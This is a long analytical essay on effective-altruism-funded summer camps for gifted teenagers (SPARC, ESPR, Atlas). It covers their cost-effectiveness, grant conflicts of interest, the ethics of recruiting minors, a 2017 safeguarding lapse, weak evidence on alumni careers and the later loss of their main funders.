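Without the scholarship, each place would have cost $35,000. Adding $50,000 multiplies that cost by 2.4. To keep the program as cost-effective, the scholarship must either raise the share of students who change course by the same factor, such as from 5% to 12%, or attract students whose later work is 2.4 times as valuable. Either is possible, but a funder should want some evidence before paying for 100 scholarships.

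The best reply to this arithmetic is that a funder cannot buy unlimited places at $5,000. SPARC takes about 30 students a year and depends on teachers who have other jobs. A funder with plenty of money and few good uses for it, as the Future Fund had in early 2022, might reasonably pay much more for additional places. This argument supports spending more on staff and new camps, but it supports the scholarship only if the money attracted students whom a free camp could not.

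The calculation also leaves out everything else the students do. The table doesn't count an air quality network or a good career in medicine, although many people would consider either a success. It also gives all AI safety careers the same value, although the case for a talent search depends on some being far more valuable than others.

One defender of Atlas said that its results would not be visible for five to ten years, and another thought critics should leave the founders alone for a few years and then judge them by what they had achieved. It was reasonable to wait before judging the students' careers, but the founders could have tested how applicants responded to different award sizes in the first year, for example by advertising different amounts in different countries. This would have cost less than paying everyone $50,000.

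### How Open Philanthropy handled a conflict of interest

The EA Forum post also questioned whether a personal relationship had affected Open Philanthropy's first grant to Atlas. Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the employee who investigated the grant had followed its relationship disclosure policy, and that the people who approve grants had reviewed the disclosure and let the employee continue.

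Open Philanthropy expects such cases because its staff often know the people they fund. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says refusing every grant with a personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities. Investigators must disclose relevant relationships internally before anyone approves the grant.

Under the rules described in Open Philanthropy's later *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, investigators update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and the legal team decides which ones require action. In a mild case, the investigator may only have to tell the other people approving the grant. In a more serious one, Open Philanthropy may take the investigator off the grant or ask someone independent to evaluate it.

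The reply shows that Open Philanthropy knew about the relationship and did not consider it serious enough to remove the investigator. Open Philanthropy didn't say whether anyone independent had also evaluated Atlas. That matters because people who approve a grant can allow for an investigator's possible bias but still depend on that investigator for much of what they know about the program.

Open Philanthropy's website did not indicate that there was anything to disclose about the grant. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing these disclosures in August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees. It could have told the public more while still protecting their privacy, for instance by stating that a grant had involved a conflict of interest and whether an independent reviewer had examined it.

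## Is it acceptable to recruit minors to these ideas?

Some people who want effective altruism to grow object to recruiting in high schools. In a short EA Forum post, a writer named Joey said that outreach to people under 20 "always makes me cringe". Joey felt it was like targeting the young and naive, which a movement with good ideas should not need to do. Joey also thought that people so young are years from achieving much and have plenty of time to lose interest. But Joey, who found the movement in their early 20s, believed they would have benefited from hearing about it as a teenager.

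The ethical worry about recruiting minors combines four objections: teenagers are easily influenced, they and their parents may not know what the funder hopes for, money and an intense camp add pressure, and young people may take on distressing beliefs or narrow their careers too early. A program can address one objection but not another; for example, a camp could explain its funding fully to parents and still frighten a 16-year-old.

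The students' ages also matter. ESPR does not admit students under 16 because of restrictions at its venue, while Atlas accepted 13-year-olds in 2023. Both also accepted 18- and 19-year-olds, who are legal adults and no younger than the first-year university students whom effective altruism groups recruit.

### Are teenagers too easily influenced?

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (2020), an EA Forum user named Buck argued that the EA movement had become too pessimistic about outreach to high schoolers. One possible benefit, Buck wrote, was that younger people "might be easier to convert", because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting. Buck credited several of the post's points, without saying which, to Claire Zabel, who investigated Open Philanthropy's $510,000 grant to ESPR.

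Critics fear something close to what Buck listed as a benefit. If an argument persuades a 16-year-old mainly because they have never met anyone who could rebut it, the recruiter has gained a supporter without learning whether the argument is sound.

Several commenters disliked the word "convert". One preferred to give people information that would help them make better decisions "by their own lights". Buck replied that "convert" was a standard marketing term. Another commenter pointed out that marketers use it for a specific action, such as a purchase, and that it sounds like a change of religion when no such action is specified.

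Another commenter thought that good students work hard to make authority figures like them, and might enthusiastically endorse views they don't hold strongly. If so, camps influence students less than it appears, but staff also have trouble noticing when a student is only being agreeable.

A former ESPR student in the same discussion felt that outreach to high schoolers was more ethically questionable than outreach to university students, because high schoolers are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. The camps deliberately introduce students to such people. The former student, who first attended at 17, still called the experience "incredibly positive" and said that ESPR had not strongly emphasized effective altruism.

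The usual defense is that somebody will influence teenagers anyway, so people with good values might as well try, carefully. Critics answered that the amount of influence matters, and that most teenagers never encounter such a strong and deliberate effort to promote any set of ideas. One critic called effective altruism's values more "totalizing" than most alternatives, meaning that they can take over every part of a person's life. How totalizing they are depends on what a camp teaches, because the idea that your career should go to preventing human extinction is much harder to confine to one part of your life than Bayes' theorem is.

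People can still be reached as adults, which weakens the defense of recruiting minors. Commenters cited a 2019 survey of effective altruists in which engagement was highest among those who first got involved at 20. People who joined at 18 or 19 were about as engaged as those who joined at 21, and people who joined at 17 were similar to those who joined at 22 or 23. The survey can't show how the same person would have reacted at a different age, but it gives little reason to recruit people before they are adults.

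### Did students and parents know what the funders wanted?

A family needs to know what a camp teaches and why its funder is paying for it to make an informed choice. The table compares the funder's purposes with the programs' descriptions of themselves. The funder's purposes come from Open Philanthropy and from copies of its grant descriptions in Longterm Wiki's *Grant* and Longterm Wiki's *Atlas Fellowship — General Support*. The programs' descriptions come from the two versions of *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, a summary of a web page by ESPR (2021), and a call for applicants, *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo*. The dates of the two sets of sources match for Atlas but only roughly for ESPR.

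| | What the funder hoped for | What the program told applicants | How far they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlas, 2022** | "Highly impactful careers"; a larger community working on catastrophic risks | Freedom from worry about money, and a chance to do something "that actually matters"; both funders named | The ambition matches; the cause is much vaguer |
| **Atlas, 2023** | "Impactful" careers; a larger community focused on catastrophic risks | Intellectual and entrepreneurial development, "rather than things like career plan changes" | Poorly on careers; staff did mention their interest in AI risk |
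| **ESPR, about 2021** | A larger community focused on catastrophic risks | Quantitative skills and techniques for everyday life; funder named | Poorly on purpose |
| **ESPR, ages 16–20** | The same, with a much larger grant | The same skills, with AI safety among the subjects | Better on content, poorly on purpose |

The contrast is sharpest in the 2023 row. In the month Open Philanthropy recommended that year's grant, Atlas told applicants that it chose instructors to help students "achieve and clarify their own values (rather than trying to change them)".

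Both statements could be sincere. An instructor may care only about how well a student thinks, while the donor hopes that clear thinking will lead some students to AI safety. But a parent who read only the announcement could easily have concluded that nobody was funding the program to influence students' careers.

None of the four cases involved a secret funder. A parent could look up Open Philanthropy and, with some effort, find the page for the grant. SPARC's staff reviewed the page about their 2016 grant before publication, and ESPR's staff did the same for the $510,000 grant, so the organizers knew what was on at least some of these pages and were in a good position to pass the information on.

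The organizers may have felt it wasn't their place to advertise the funder's hopes. A commenter on Buck's post wrote that ESPR had changed since its first camp and was not trying to maximize the number of students who joined effective altruism. If that is right, presenting the funder's aim as the camp's own would have misled families in the opposite direction. The organizers could have avoided both problems by stating the aim and attributing it to the funder.

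One online critic suspected that ESPR attracted teenagers with lessons in rationality when its real purpose was to bring them into a community and give them the right ethics. According to Shen, the 2017 staff argued over this goal, which makes a single hidden purpose unlikely but also shows that some of them did want to recruit.

Many families hear about a camp secondhand, which puts them at a further remove from its funder. *European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a page in the student resources of Homerton College, Cambridge, describes a camp for mathematically talented students and adds that current Cambridge students recommend it. A teenager would reasonably trust that recommendation but would learn nothing from it about catastrophic risk.

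Open Philanthropy also supported a camp that was labeled much more plainly. In July 2022 it recommended about $322,000 for the Apollo Fellowship, a summer camp for high school and first-year college students who take part in competitive debate. Longterm Wiki lists the grant as *Apollo Fellowship — Effective Altruism Debate Camp*. If the camp's publicity also mentioned effective altruism, applicants knew what they were being offered, and as debaters they would have been unusually well prepared to argue against it.

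PAIR was similarly direct about its focus on AI in its call for students, *Apply now to rationality camps ESPR and PAIR*.

Émile Torres, a critic outside the movement, argued more broadly in Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* (2022) that longtermists choose their words for appeal and hide their stranger beliefs. Torres's main example was the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. MacAskill thought it was probably true that long-run outcomes should concern us most, but favored a weaker definition of longtermism, partly because it appealed to more of the public.

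Torres's complaint was about a book campaign aimed at adults, who can read the reviews, and it applies only partly to the camps. Teaching a modest idea to people who may never want the ambitious one isn't deceptive, and a student who comes to learn game theory does learn it. It becomes deceptive if the staff see the modest idea as a first step and don't tell the students what they hope it will lead to.

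### Did the money and the setting add pressure?

Fellows could keep their scholarships whatever they said at the summer program, so they probably felt the most pressure from the money earlier, during the application, which included an essay on AI risk. In the EA Forum discussion of February 2023, one finalist said they had not faked anything but firmly believed that applicants had to frame their answers to suit how Atlas's staff seemed to think, judging from the website. The finalist compared this to applying to American colleges, which Atlas had hoped to free students from.

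Some pressure could have continued after the camp, because the staff still controlled the scholarship trust and the Atlas Fund. A Fellow who hoped for a grant the following year had a reason to stay on good terms with them. Nobody has produced evidence that Atlas used this power to reward agreement, but a 17-year-old might still have been careful about disagreeing with the staff.

SPARC and ESPR don't pay students, so any pressure on them is social. Students spend ten days in the same building with adults they admire and other clever teenagers, often far from home. Atlas advertised this, promising "people who take ideas seriously" and late-night discussions. Some Fellows reported afterward that adults had taken their arguments seriously for the first time. For a lonely, gifted teenager, being taken seriously could be the best thing about the program, but it could also make those adults very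 hard to contradict.

Attendance is voluntary, as defenders point out, but students agree to go before they have met the staff or heard the ideas, and a 16-year-old in a foreign country can't easily leave on the third day. The freedom to skip some sessions, which SPARC and Atlas both gave their students, matters more, because a student who finds the talk on AI risk oppressive can play a board game instead.

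Atlas's organizers also said they wanted argument. One wrote in the February 2023 discussion that the staff had recently been talking about how to get "disagreeable people" to apply and feel comfortable. This is good evidence of what the staff intended, but only the students could say whether a shy student felt free to call the case for AI risk wrong.

### Distressing beliefs and early choices

Buck's post argues for more outreach but is frank about possible harm. Buck worried that involvement in the rationality community could leave young people feeling isolated from society and less willing to do the dull work that school and college require. Some people, Buck wrote, "go down weird rabbit holes and then decide to become monks or something". Thinking about AI risk can also disorient people, and Buck suspected that young people were more vulnerable to this.

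Buck also worried that people who join effective altruism sometimes stop doing mathematics for fun because they feel they must study something important, such as AI safety. This would be a particular loss for SPARC's students, whose talent grew out of that kind of play. A 16-year-old who drops number theory to read about AI might become a less original thinker, and possibly a worse AI researcher.

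In *Pitfalls to consider when community building with young people*, EA Forum writer Frances described a slower process, using a hypothetical undergraduate who goes to every meeting of the local effective altruism group until all their friends are members. After graduating, the student moves into a house with other members and feels that only a job at an effective altruist organization will do. Leaving the movement would then mean losing their friends, home and career plan at once. Frances was thinking mainly of university students, did not know how often this happened, and noted that other professions have the same problem.

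There is little direct evidence that the camps have harmed students. The former ESPR student who enjoyed the camp so much also knew people with "pretty negative experiences", mostly related to rationality rather than effective altruism, but this is one person's report about an unknown number of others. It does suggest that a camp could upset students without mentioning AI, for example by teaching them to question all their motives at an age when many are already unsure of themselves.

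Parents could have other objections. A commenter on Buck's post imagined teenagers giving away their pocket money, moving abroad or changing their career plans because of something they had read, and parents organizing against whoever was responsible. The commenter treated this mainly as a risk to the movement's reputation. But parents who would object if they learned the facts have a legitimate interest in knowing them beforehand, whether or not anyone complains online.

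Two replies have some merit. The first is that teenagers already hear about frightening subjects, and schools teach climate change before students turn 18. If the danger from AI is real, an honest and careful explanation may help a worried student more than silence. The second is that the programs cover a wide range of subjects. A camp with classes on psychology, economics and negotiation could open up more careers than it closes for a student who has spent five years training for olympiads.

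A school, however, has no particular interest in whether its pupils become climate scientists. When the people explaining a danger also want help with it, students can feel personally responsible for solving it. A community organizer in Germany who replied to Frances sensibly suggested that any program for high schoolers should repeatedly encourage them to explore other paths and opinions and to keep friends outside effective altruism.

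### Other people recruit teenagers too

The comparison most favorable to the camps is with universities, which run summer programs for able teenagers and hope that some will later apply for admission. But this hope is well known, and a university has little to gain from a student choosing one career over another. Students who enroll will also meet professors with widely differing views.

Religious youth camps are closer in content, because they too offer young people a view of what matters most in life. The similarity is weaker for a student who attends SPARC to learn causal inference and ignores the rest. Another difference is that a religious camp usually has its religion in its name, and parents often send their children because they share the faith. If a church ran a free mathematics camp in the hope of finding future missionaries, most parents would expect the church to tell them about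 that aim, even if the mathematics was excellent.

Companies also court talented students. Trading firms now sponsor SPARC, presumably hoping to hire some of its alumni. Parents can guess that motive more easily than a philanthropist's, because the philanthropist doesn't stand to profit. The philanthropist's motive is in one sense more generous, but it needs more explanation. SPARC should arguably be equally open about its current sponsors, since a camp that steers mathematicians toward finance influences their careers just as one that steers them toward AI safety does.

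The armed forces ask far more of teenagers than any of these camps do. A recruit signs a binding contract and may have to risk their life, while a SPARC student has no obligations after the camp ends. The United States therefore requires a parent's consent before a 17-year-old can enlist. Military recruiters also wear uniforms, so teenagers know the purpose of the conversation.

Charities that use teenagers as public advocates have faced a similar problem with consent. In Devex's *How to ethically work with child advocates*, the child protection consultant Amy Travis asked of prominent young activists, "are they capable of making these decisions and how are they being protected?" Most of the danger to those activists comes from publicity, which the camps don't generally expose students to. But her question about whether young people are capable of making these decisions still applies to a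 13-year-old invited to think about human extinction.

These comparisons show that trying to influence teenagers is common, not that it is harmless. People object to military recruitment in schools for some of the same reasons they object to the camps. The other recruiters do better at being recognizable as recruiters.

### Safeguarding

The best-documented failure happened at ESPR in 2017. The account comes from CFAR, which helped run the camp. CFAR let a man assist at ESPR although many CFAR staff had found him sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. During the camp, he invited an underage student to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp's director for permission to invite the student.

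By the time other staff stepped in to stop it, the student had already decided not to go. The student does not believe they were harmed, and CFAR does not believe any other student was either.

CFAR stopped inviting the man to youth programs but did not ban him from its other events. In January 2018 one of his former partners brought allegations of abuse to a panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend its events. In April the panel recommended against banning him, and CFAR's leaders agreed. The leaders reversed that decision in September, when public posts described the allegations, which CFAR considers credible. CFAR then told ESPR's students and their parents about the allegations.

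CFAR called its decision to let him help at ESPR "particularly unwise" and admitted that it had spent little time vetting volunteers and guests. It adopted new policies that made it easier for staff to veto an invitation or report a concern. It also parted ways with the employee who had asked for permission, partly because of the incident.

The episode was serious even though the student stayed at the camp. An adult helper had already made the invitation, and an employee had helped him, so the student's safety depended on other staff hearing about it in time. Buck's post had given the risk of abuse a single sentence. A commenter on the post called the episode "a terrible track record" and wanted strong assurance that organizers had learned from it before anyone expanded such outreach.

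ESPR has since become independent of CFAR, so CFAR's new policies are weak evidence about the camp today. Its FAQ now has a note for parents. Staff meet all minors at the airport and provide travel to the venue, and some have certificates in first aid and crisis intervention. There are about a dozen staff for 30 students, and parents can contact the camp with concerns. The FAQ doesn't cover background checks, supervision at night, parental consent or how a student could report a member of staff.

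Atlas published even less on its main page, which described the venue, costs and schedule for students as young as 13 but did not mention supervision or consent. Both programs may well have put such rules in the forms they sent to families after admission, but parents would not have seen those forms when deciding whether to let a child apply.

Universities that work with teenagers tend to publish much more about safeguarding. Imperial College London's *Safeguarding and child protection policy* (2018, updated October 2025) names two people in charge of safeguarding, two deputies and seven first aiders for adolescent mental health. Georgia Tech's *Youth Programs Policy* requires background checks and training for all staff and volunteers in direct contact with minors, enough supervisors for each age group, and a procedure for handling staff misconduct. Harvard College, in its *Policy for the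 Safety and Protection of Minors*, asks organizers for a form in which parents authorize their child's participation. Outreach staff at the University of East Anglia have enhanced criminal record checks, according to its *Keeping Young People Safe*.

Small charities can't copy everything a university does, but their size doesn't justify publishing nothing about how they supervise students. Davidson Institute's *Supervision*, from another residential program for gifted students, explains that assistants live in the dormitories, go to classes with the students and supervise activities. A camp could put the same information on its website in an afternoon. Background checks cost more, and they might not have caught the volunteer at ESPR, since no allegations had reached CFAR when it chose him. A rule against private invitations from staff to students would have applied to him.

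### What would critics and defenders accept?

Joey objects to the age group itself, so no high school program could satisfy Joey. Most of the other critics object to how programs recruit, and a camp could meet many of their demands without giving up its curriculum.

The easiest step is to tell families about the funder's hopes before students apply. A camp could write: "Our main donor hopes that some students will later work on reducing risks from AI. We teach arguments for and against that choice, and nothing you receive from us depends on what you decide." Defenders who think the ideas are good should have little trouble with this. Some families would stay away, but those families would have felt misled if they had found out later.

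Critics would also want the camp to invite at least one capable teacher who thinks the worry about AI is exaggerated. Non-Trivial did something similar when it added criticism of effective altruism to its worksheets. For safety, parents could reasonably ask the camp to publish rules on staff conduct and name someone outside the camp who would handle complaints.

Whether recruiting minors is acceptable also depends on what a program asks of them. Some earlier outreach asked little of students. According to *High School EA Outreach*, a 2019 compilation of results, students influenced their schools' existing fundraisers and directed about NZ$10,000 to charities that effective altruists favor. A student who regrets that decision can support a different charity next year. Choosing a degree or moving abroad is harder to undo, so staff could avoid pressing students on such choices until they have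 been home for several months and talked to people who did not attend the camp.

Defenders would probably oppose a rule against staying in touch with alumni, because friendships and mentoring are much of what students value. Critics have a stronger case for limits when the mentor can also give students money or jobs. A camp could separate mentoring from funding by having people who did not teach the students decide on their grants.

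Age would remain the hardest point to settle. A 17-year-old about to choose a university has to make a decision about careers anyway and can use the information, but a 13-year-old won't face that decision for years. Atlas gave no public reason for lowering its minimum age from 14.

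## Did the programs change what students went on to do?

The programs probably changed what some students went on to do, but nobody has shown how many. Former students credit the camps with a great deal, and at least a few have gone into work that the funders wanted to encourage, but no public study compares students of SPARC, ESPR or Atlas with similar teenagers who never went.

### What former students say

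The former student who called ESPR "incredibly positive" also thought it had significantly raised the amount of good they could expect to do in their life. They were commenting on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*. Another commenter there had read the "Sequences", a long series of LessWrong essays, at about 14 and attended a CFAR workshop before university. This person thought both would have affected them less at a later age.

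Both accounts are good evidence that people value what they learned young, but they do little to establish the camps' effect, because neither writer can know how their life would have gone otherwise. The second also shows that a teenager could find many of the same ideas online for free.

One Atlas Fellow hoped that some of the 60 or so Fellows heading for technical degrees would join AI safety. He based this partly on the Fellows he still knew, who he admitted may not be typical. Atlas recruited through olympiads, so many of the 60 had probably chosen their subject before they applied. He himself went to work for a company trying to make medical supplies cheaper to distribute, which is useful work but not what Open Philanthropy meant its budget for catastrophic risks to produce.

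### Where the alumni went

SPARC's organizers say on Manifund that alumni have founded companies with high valuations and published notable research, but they give no names or numbers. Alumni named in other public sources include Evan Chen, who coaches olympiad students, and Ofer Grossman, who joined SPARC's staff. Owen Shen also went from student to staff member at ESPR. Alumni who return to teach help keep a camp running, but they are not the final result for a funder who wants the camp to produce researchers.

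Buck wrote in 2020 that a "decent number" of SPARC and ESPR alumni were working directly on problems that effective altruists consider most important. Commenters disagreed about how many:

- One could not think of anybody in Britain or the rest of Europe who had come through these camps, or through a less selective schools program, and now worked full-time in effective altruism. This person guessed that fewer than 1% of students did so.
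- Another replied that at least a couple of alumni were at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that studied threats to humanity.
- A third had looked at the results of similar programs and was excited about the careers of one participant in three.

The last commenter cautioned that the figure was a subjective judgment, that they had an incentive to be optimistic, and that the programs may not have caused those careers. The guesses also measure different things, and many more students will look promising than will take a full-time job in the field.

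In 2020 it was too early for a proper count, because most of EuroSPARC's first students, who were 16 to 19 in 2016, were still studying. They are now about 26 to 29, so the organizers could find out what most of them do for a living.

### Do jobs in AI companies and finance count?

A count of alumni "working in AI" could mislead a funder who cares about AI safety. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety researchers, but they also build some of the most capable AI systems. A mathematician who learns about AI at camp may end up working on safety or on making these systems more capable.

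Suppose a camp causes ten students to go into AI, six to work on safety and four to make models more capable. If each of the four does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the net gain is two safety researchers. If each does one and a half times as much harm, there is no gain. Others would say that the four do no harm, or that having careful people in those jobs makes the technology safer. SPARC's 2015 proposal called for a generation of "safety-conscious" AI researchers, which is roughly the second view.

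Open Philanthropy seems to have had some sympathy with this view too. When it surveyed people in longtermist work in 2020, its advisers scored the expected value of each person's career, and OpenAI employees tended to score highly, according to Eli Rose, who ran the survey. By that standard, a SPARC student who joined OpenAI could have been one of the camp's best results. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would count the same student as a bad result. The job title wouldn't be enough to support either judgment, because the same company often has both safety and capabilities teams.

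Careers in finance are simpler to assess. An alumnus who becomes a trader in order to donate the earnings is doing something effective altruists have long encouraged. If the alumnus keeps the money instead, this does no harm to AI safety, but the funder has paid for a place without getting what it wanted. SPARC doesn't publish how many of its alumni work in finance, so outsiders can't tell how many its trading-firm sponsors have hired.

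### What the organizers measured

Most of the organizers' own evidence describes how students felt at the end of a program. Shen's review of the 2017 ESPR camp is unusually candid. He thought that about six students had gained a lot, but he had no comparison group. According to Impala, Atlas told the tax authorities that its 2022 sessions had improved students' analytical abilities and their confidence that they could affect the world. It did not say how it had measured either. When Atlas's founders closed the program, they said it had fallen short of their hopes.

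It is also hard to conclude much from the discouraging early results of other high school outreach. Students for High-Impact Charity, which taught effective altruism in schools, suspended that work after it attracted little lasting interest. Buck argued that such programs were short and didn't select their students, and that a few hours of talks would have done equally badly with randomly chosen undergraduates. Open Philanthropy agreed in 2021 that these results were weak evidence about programs for carefully chosen students.

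### Open Philanthropy's survey

Open Philanthropy gathered better evidence through a survey between September and November 2020. It asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to name people whose careers seemed especially valuable for the long-run future. According to its account of the methods, it invited 242 people to take the survey, offered each $200, and received 217 replies. Rose guessed that a typical respondent spent about three hours on the questions.

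The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed whatever had made them likely to do more good than people of similar ability and background, first for ages 11 to 19 and then for their adult lives. They picked the four most important items. They were shown a list of 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups only after this, and rated them from "hindered my positive impact a lot" to "helped me a lot". Rose converted these ratings into points, from −10 to +10.

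Open Philanthropy published little about the camps. It reported that several respondents said SPARC and ESPR had helped them and that they would recommend the camps to similar people. Neither camp is among the ten influences Rose named as the strongest. CFAR is among them, but Rose credited its main workshops and two programs it worked on with MIRI. Rose published only the ten highest scores on each measure, because publishing low scores might have given an unfairly bad impression of the other influences.

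"Several" is unlikely to mean a large share of the respondents, since even ten people would be under 5%. But the camps were small, so a few people could still be a good result. SPARC had probably taught about 180 students by the end of 2017. If five of them were in the survey, that would be nearly 3% of its students, several times the 1 in 200 that would have justified the first grant under the assumptions used earlier. However, five is a guess, and the comparison assumes that all five owe their careers to the camp.

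#### The age at which people heard the ideas

The survey also asked when people had first met effective altruism or related ideas. Open Philanthropy reported a median age of 20, with 27% having met them by 18 and only 9% by 16. On average, respondents said the best age would have been about 16. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study at university, and only five wished they had heard later, according to Open Philanthropy's post on its other findings.

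Rose considered this a meaningful point in favor of high school outreach, even after allowing for people's tendency to remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to these ideas than they were. But everyone in the survey had eventually taken an interest in the ideas, so the results are, as *Introduction & Takeaways* acknowledges, "primarily data about success stories".

For example, if a camp drew 10 students into AI safety but put off 20 others who would have joined at university, the field would end up with 10 fewer people. A survey of AI safety researchers would reach only the 10 who joined, so the camp would seem to have helped.

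Estimates of how many people hear of effective altruism young also depend heavily on who is surveyed. At a workshop Buck ran for newer longtermists, about two-thirds said they had heard of it before 18. In a much larger 2019 survey of the movement, fewer than 5% had, and the median age among the most engaged members was 22.

#### How far to trust the answers

Respondents were not entirely consistent. In a sample of 50, about a fifth named an organization, author or group among their four most important influences, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey and that it funded many of the other items on the list.

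The survey asked whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing. That is the right question, but few people can answer it about their own teenage years.

#### What Open Philanthropy concluded

In March 2022, the month of Open Philanthropy's first grant to Atlas, Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy’s Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that the survey and some unpublished analysis had made her more confident in past grants. Her team would therefore spend less time evaluating projects and more time creating new ones, including more for high school students. Its grant commitments had already grown from about $17 million in 2019 to about $60 million in 2021.

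Zabel argued that a funder learns much less from the fifth evaluation of an organization than from the first, and that her staff's time was scarcer than money. This reasoning is sensible for a group the funder knows well, but it applies less to Atlas, which had not yet taught anyone and planned to give far more money per student than the camps in the survey. Zabel also worried about wishful thinking and about favoring projects with impressive numbers, but a survey of successful people does little to prevent either.

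### The closest thing to a fair test

Leaf, a British organization that encourages able teenagers to work on large problems, has come closer than any of the larger programs to measuring its effect. Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* (2024) describes a residential program, the Changemakers Fellowship, that drew 755 applicants in 2023. Leaf and the researcher Michael Noetel compared accepted students with those who were narrowly rejected, following up after three months and adjusting for differences between the groups.

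The results were "disappointing", with some positive changes but fewer than the cost seemed to justify. Leaf's managing director estimated that the program was about a third as cost-effective as the previous year's and stopped planning residential programs.

Students' own reports would have been more favorable. Leaf later ran an online history course whose students reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers had, and Leaf considered that course promising. By 2024, its online courses cost about £250 for each student who completed them at the highest level, and these students rated their likelihood of recommending the courses at 9 out of 10 on average. The low cost is an advantage, but the ratings are also students' own reports, which had made the residential program look better than it was.

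Leaf's result shows that organizers can run this kind of comparison with little money, and that the findings may disappoint them. It doesn't show that SPARC or ESPR fails, because three months is a short time, Leaf's students were probably less exceptional, and Leaf keeps the detailed results in a private document.

### Why successful alumni prove so little

A camp that selects exceptional students will have exceptional alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Judging by Agarwal and Gaule's study, a camp that admitted 100 International Mathematical Olympiad contestants and had no effect on them would still have about 22 alumni who went on to earn doctorates in mathematics.

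The camps also select for interest. Atlas applicants analyzed an essay on AI risk, and most of the ESPR students who impressed Shen already knew the ideas before they arrived. Suppose 8 of 100 admitted students would have gone into AI safety without the camp, and 10 do after attending. If only 1 in 100 other strong mathematics students enters the field, comparing the two groups would suggest that the camp caused nine of those careers, when it caused two.

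Some students would also have come across the ideas soon afterward anyway. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 British teenagers interested in effective altruism. Leaf had introduced 22% of them to it and Non-Trivial 11%. The rest had first heard of it elsewhere, including 21% from friends, 14% at school and 10% through the philosopher Peter Singer. A camp might deepen or speed up such students' interest, but it wouldn't have started it.

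### How to find out

Without a lottery, the fairest comparison is between students just above a camp's admission line and those just below it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If a camp has 30 places, the applicants ranked 30th and 31st are probably almost equally able and interested, so luck largely decides which of them goes. Over many such pairs, any large difference in their later careers probably comes from the camp. If Shen's doubts about ranking applicants are right, ESPR's selection process is less accurate, but this comparison is more reliable because luck plays a larger part in who gets in.

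A researcher could carry it out in four steps:

1. Decide what counts as success before looking at anyone's career. One choice is full-time work on AI safety eight years after applying.
2. Take the scores from past admissions, ask the applicants for permission to use them, and choose equal numbers from each side of the line.
3. Look up their jobs and publications, so that the result doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know who attended.
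4. Record work on AI capabilities and in finance separately, so that the funder can decide how to value each.

The main obstacle is the number of students. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a share *p* of rejected students and a share *q* of admitted students enter the field, the number needed in each group is roughly

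7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*q* − *p*)².

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 25%, this gives about 97. The table shows the smallest effect detectable with groups of different sizes, if 10% of the rejected students enter the field.

| Students in each group | Share of admitted students who would have to enter the field |
|---|---|
| **30** | About 40% |
| **100** | About 25% |
| **200** | About 20% |
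| **1,000** | About 14% |

A study with 100 students in each group would have only about an even chance of clearly detecting a doubling of the rate from 10% to 20%. Detecting an increase of half a percentage point, the 1 in 200 from the earlier break-even calculation, would require about 58,000 students in each group. A camp could therefore be well worth its cost to a longtermist funder even if its effect were too small for any feasible study to detect.

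SPARC has taught roughly 450 students since 2012 and FABRIC's camps almost 400, but the test should include only those near the admissions cutoff, so the camps would have to combine their records to have enough students. Atlas was better suited to the test, with 210 Fellows and several hundred finalists over two years. Comparing the Fellows with the 210 best finalists could detect a doubling, from 10% to 20%, in the share of students with a given outcome. Many Fellows would have scored well above the cutoff, so the researcher would have to adjust for their scores. Because finalists also won small awards, the comparison would measure only what the full scholarship and the summer program added.

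The test would still have two other problems. Students rejected by one camp may go to another, and FABRIC's shared application form makes this easy, which would hide part of the effect. The test also leaves out the strongest applicants, who may account for most of a camp's value if a few people matter far more than the rest, though they are also the most likely to have done well without the camp.

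A lottery would be more convincing. SPARC could admit its 20 best applicants as usual and fill the last ten places at random from the next 20. Each summer would add ten admitted and ten rejected students to the comparison, so it would take ten years to reach 100 in each group, and several more before their careers were clear.

Skills would be quicker to test, since a short online quiz could measure estimation and calibration a year after the camp. With 100 students in each group, the quiz could detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 66th percentile. An effect of that size is reasonable to hope for from a camp that spends much of its time on these skills.

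## Why did the main funders withdraw, and what continues?

The programs lost both of their large funders. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt. In June 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding this kind of work, though it still had plenty of money. The Future Fund's collapse probably contributed to that decision, because it left Good Ventures as almost the only large donor to many of the causes both had funded.

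### Did FTX's creditors take back the Atlas money?

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023).

They had reason to worry because a bankrupt company's estate, which collects its remaining assets for creditors, can reclaim some of the payments the company made in its last years. Donations are an obvious target because the company received nothing of value in return.

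The estate did recover money meant for Atlas, but from another charity. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reports that in November 2023 FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve a settlement with the American arm of Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects. The charity agreed to hand over more than $22.5 million, which was everything it had received from FTX in 2022. In exchange, the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019, which would have been harder to win.

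Oliver Habryka pointed out the deal on the EA Forum in *Habryka's quick takes*. A reader who had looked through the court filing replied that $2.5 million of the 2022 money had been for Atlas.

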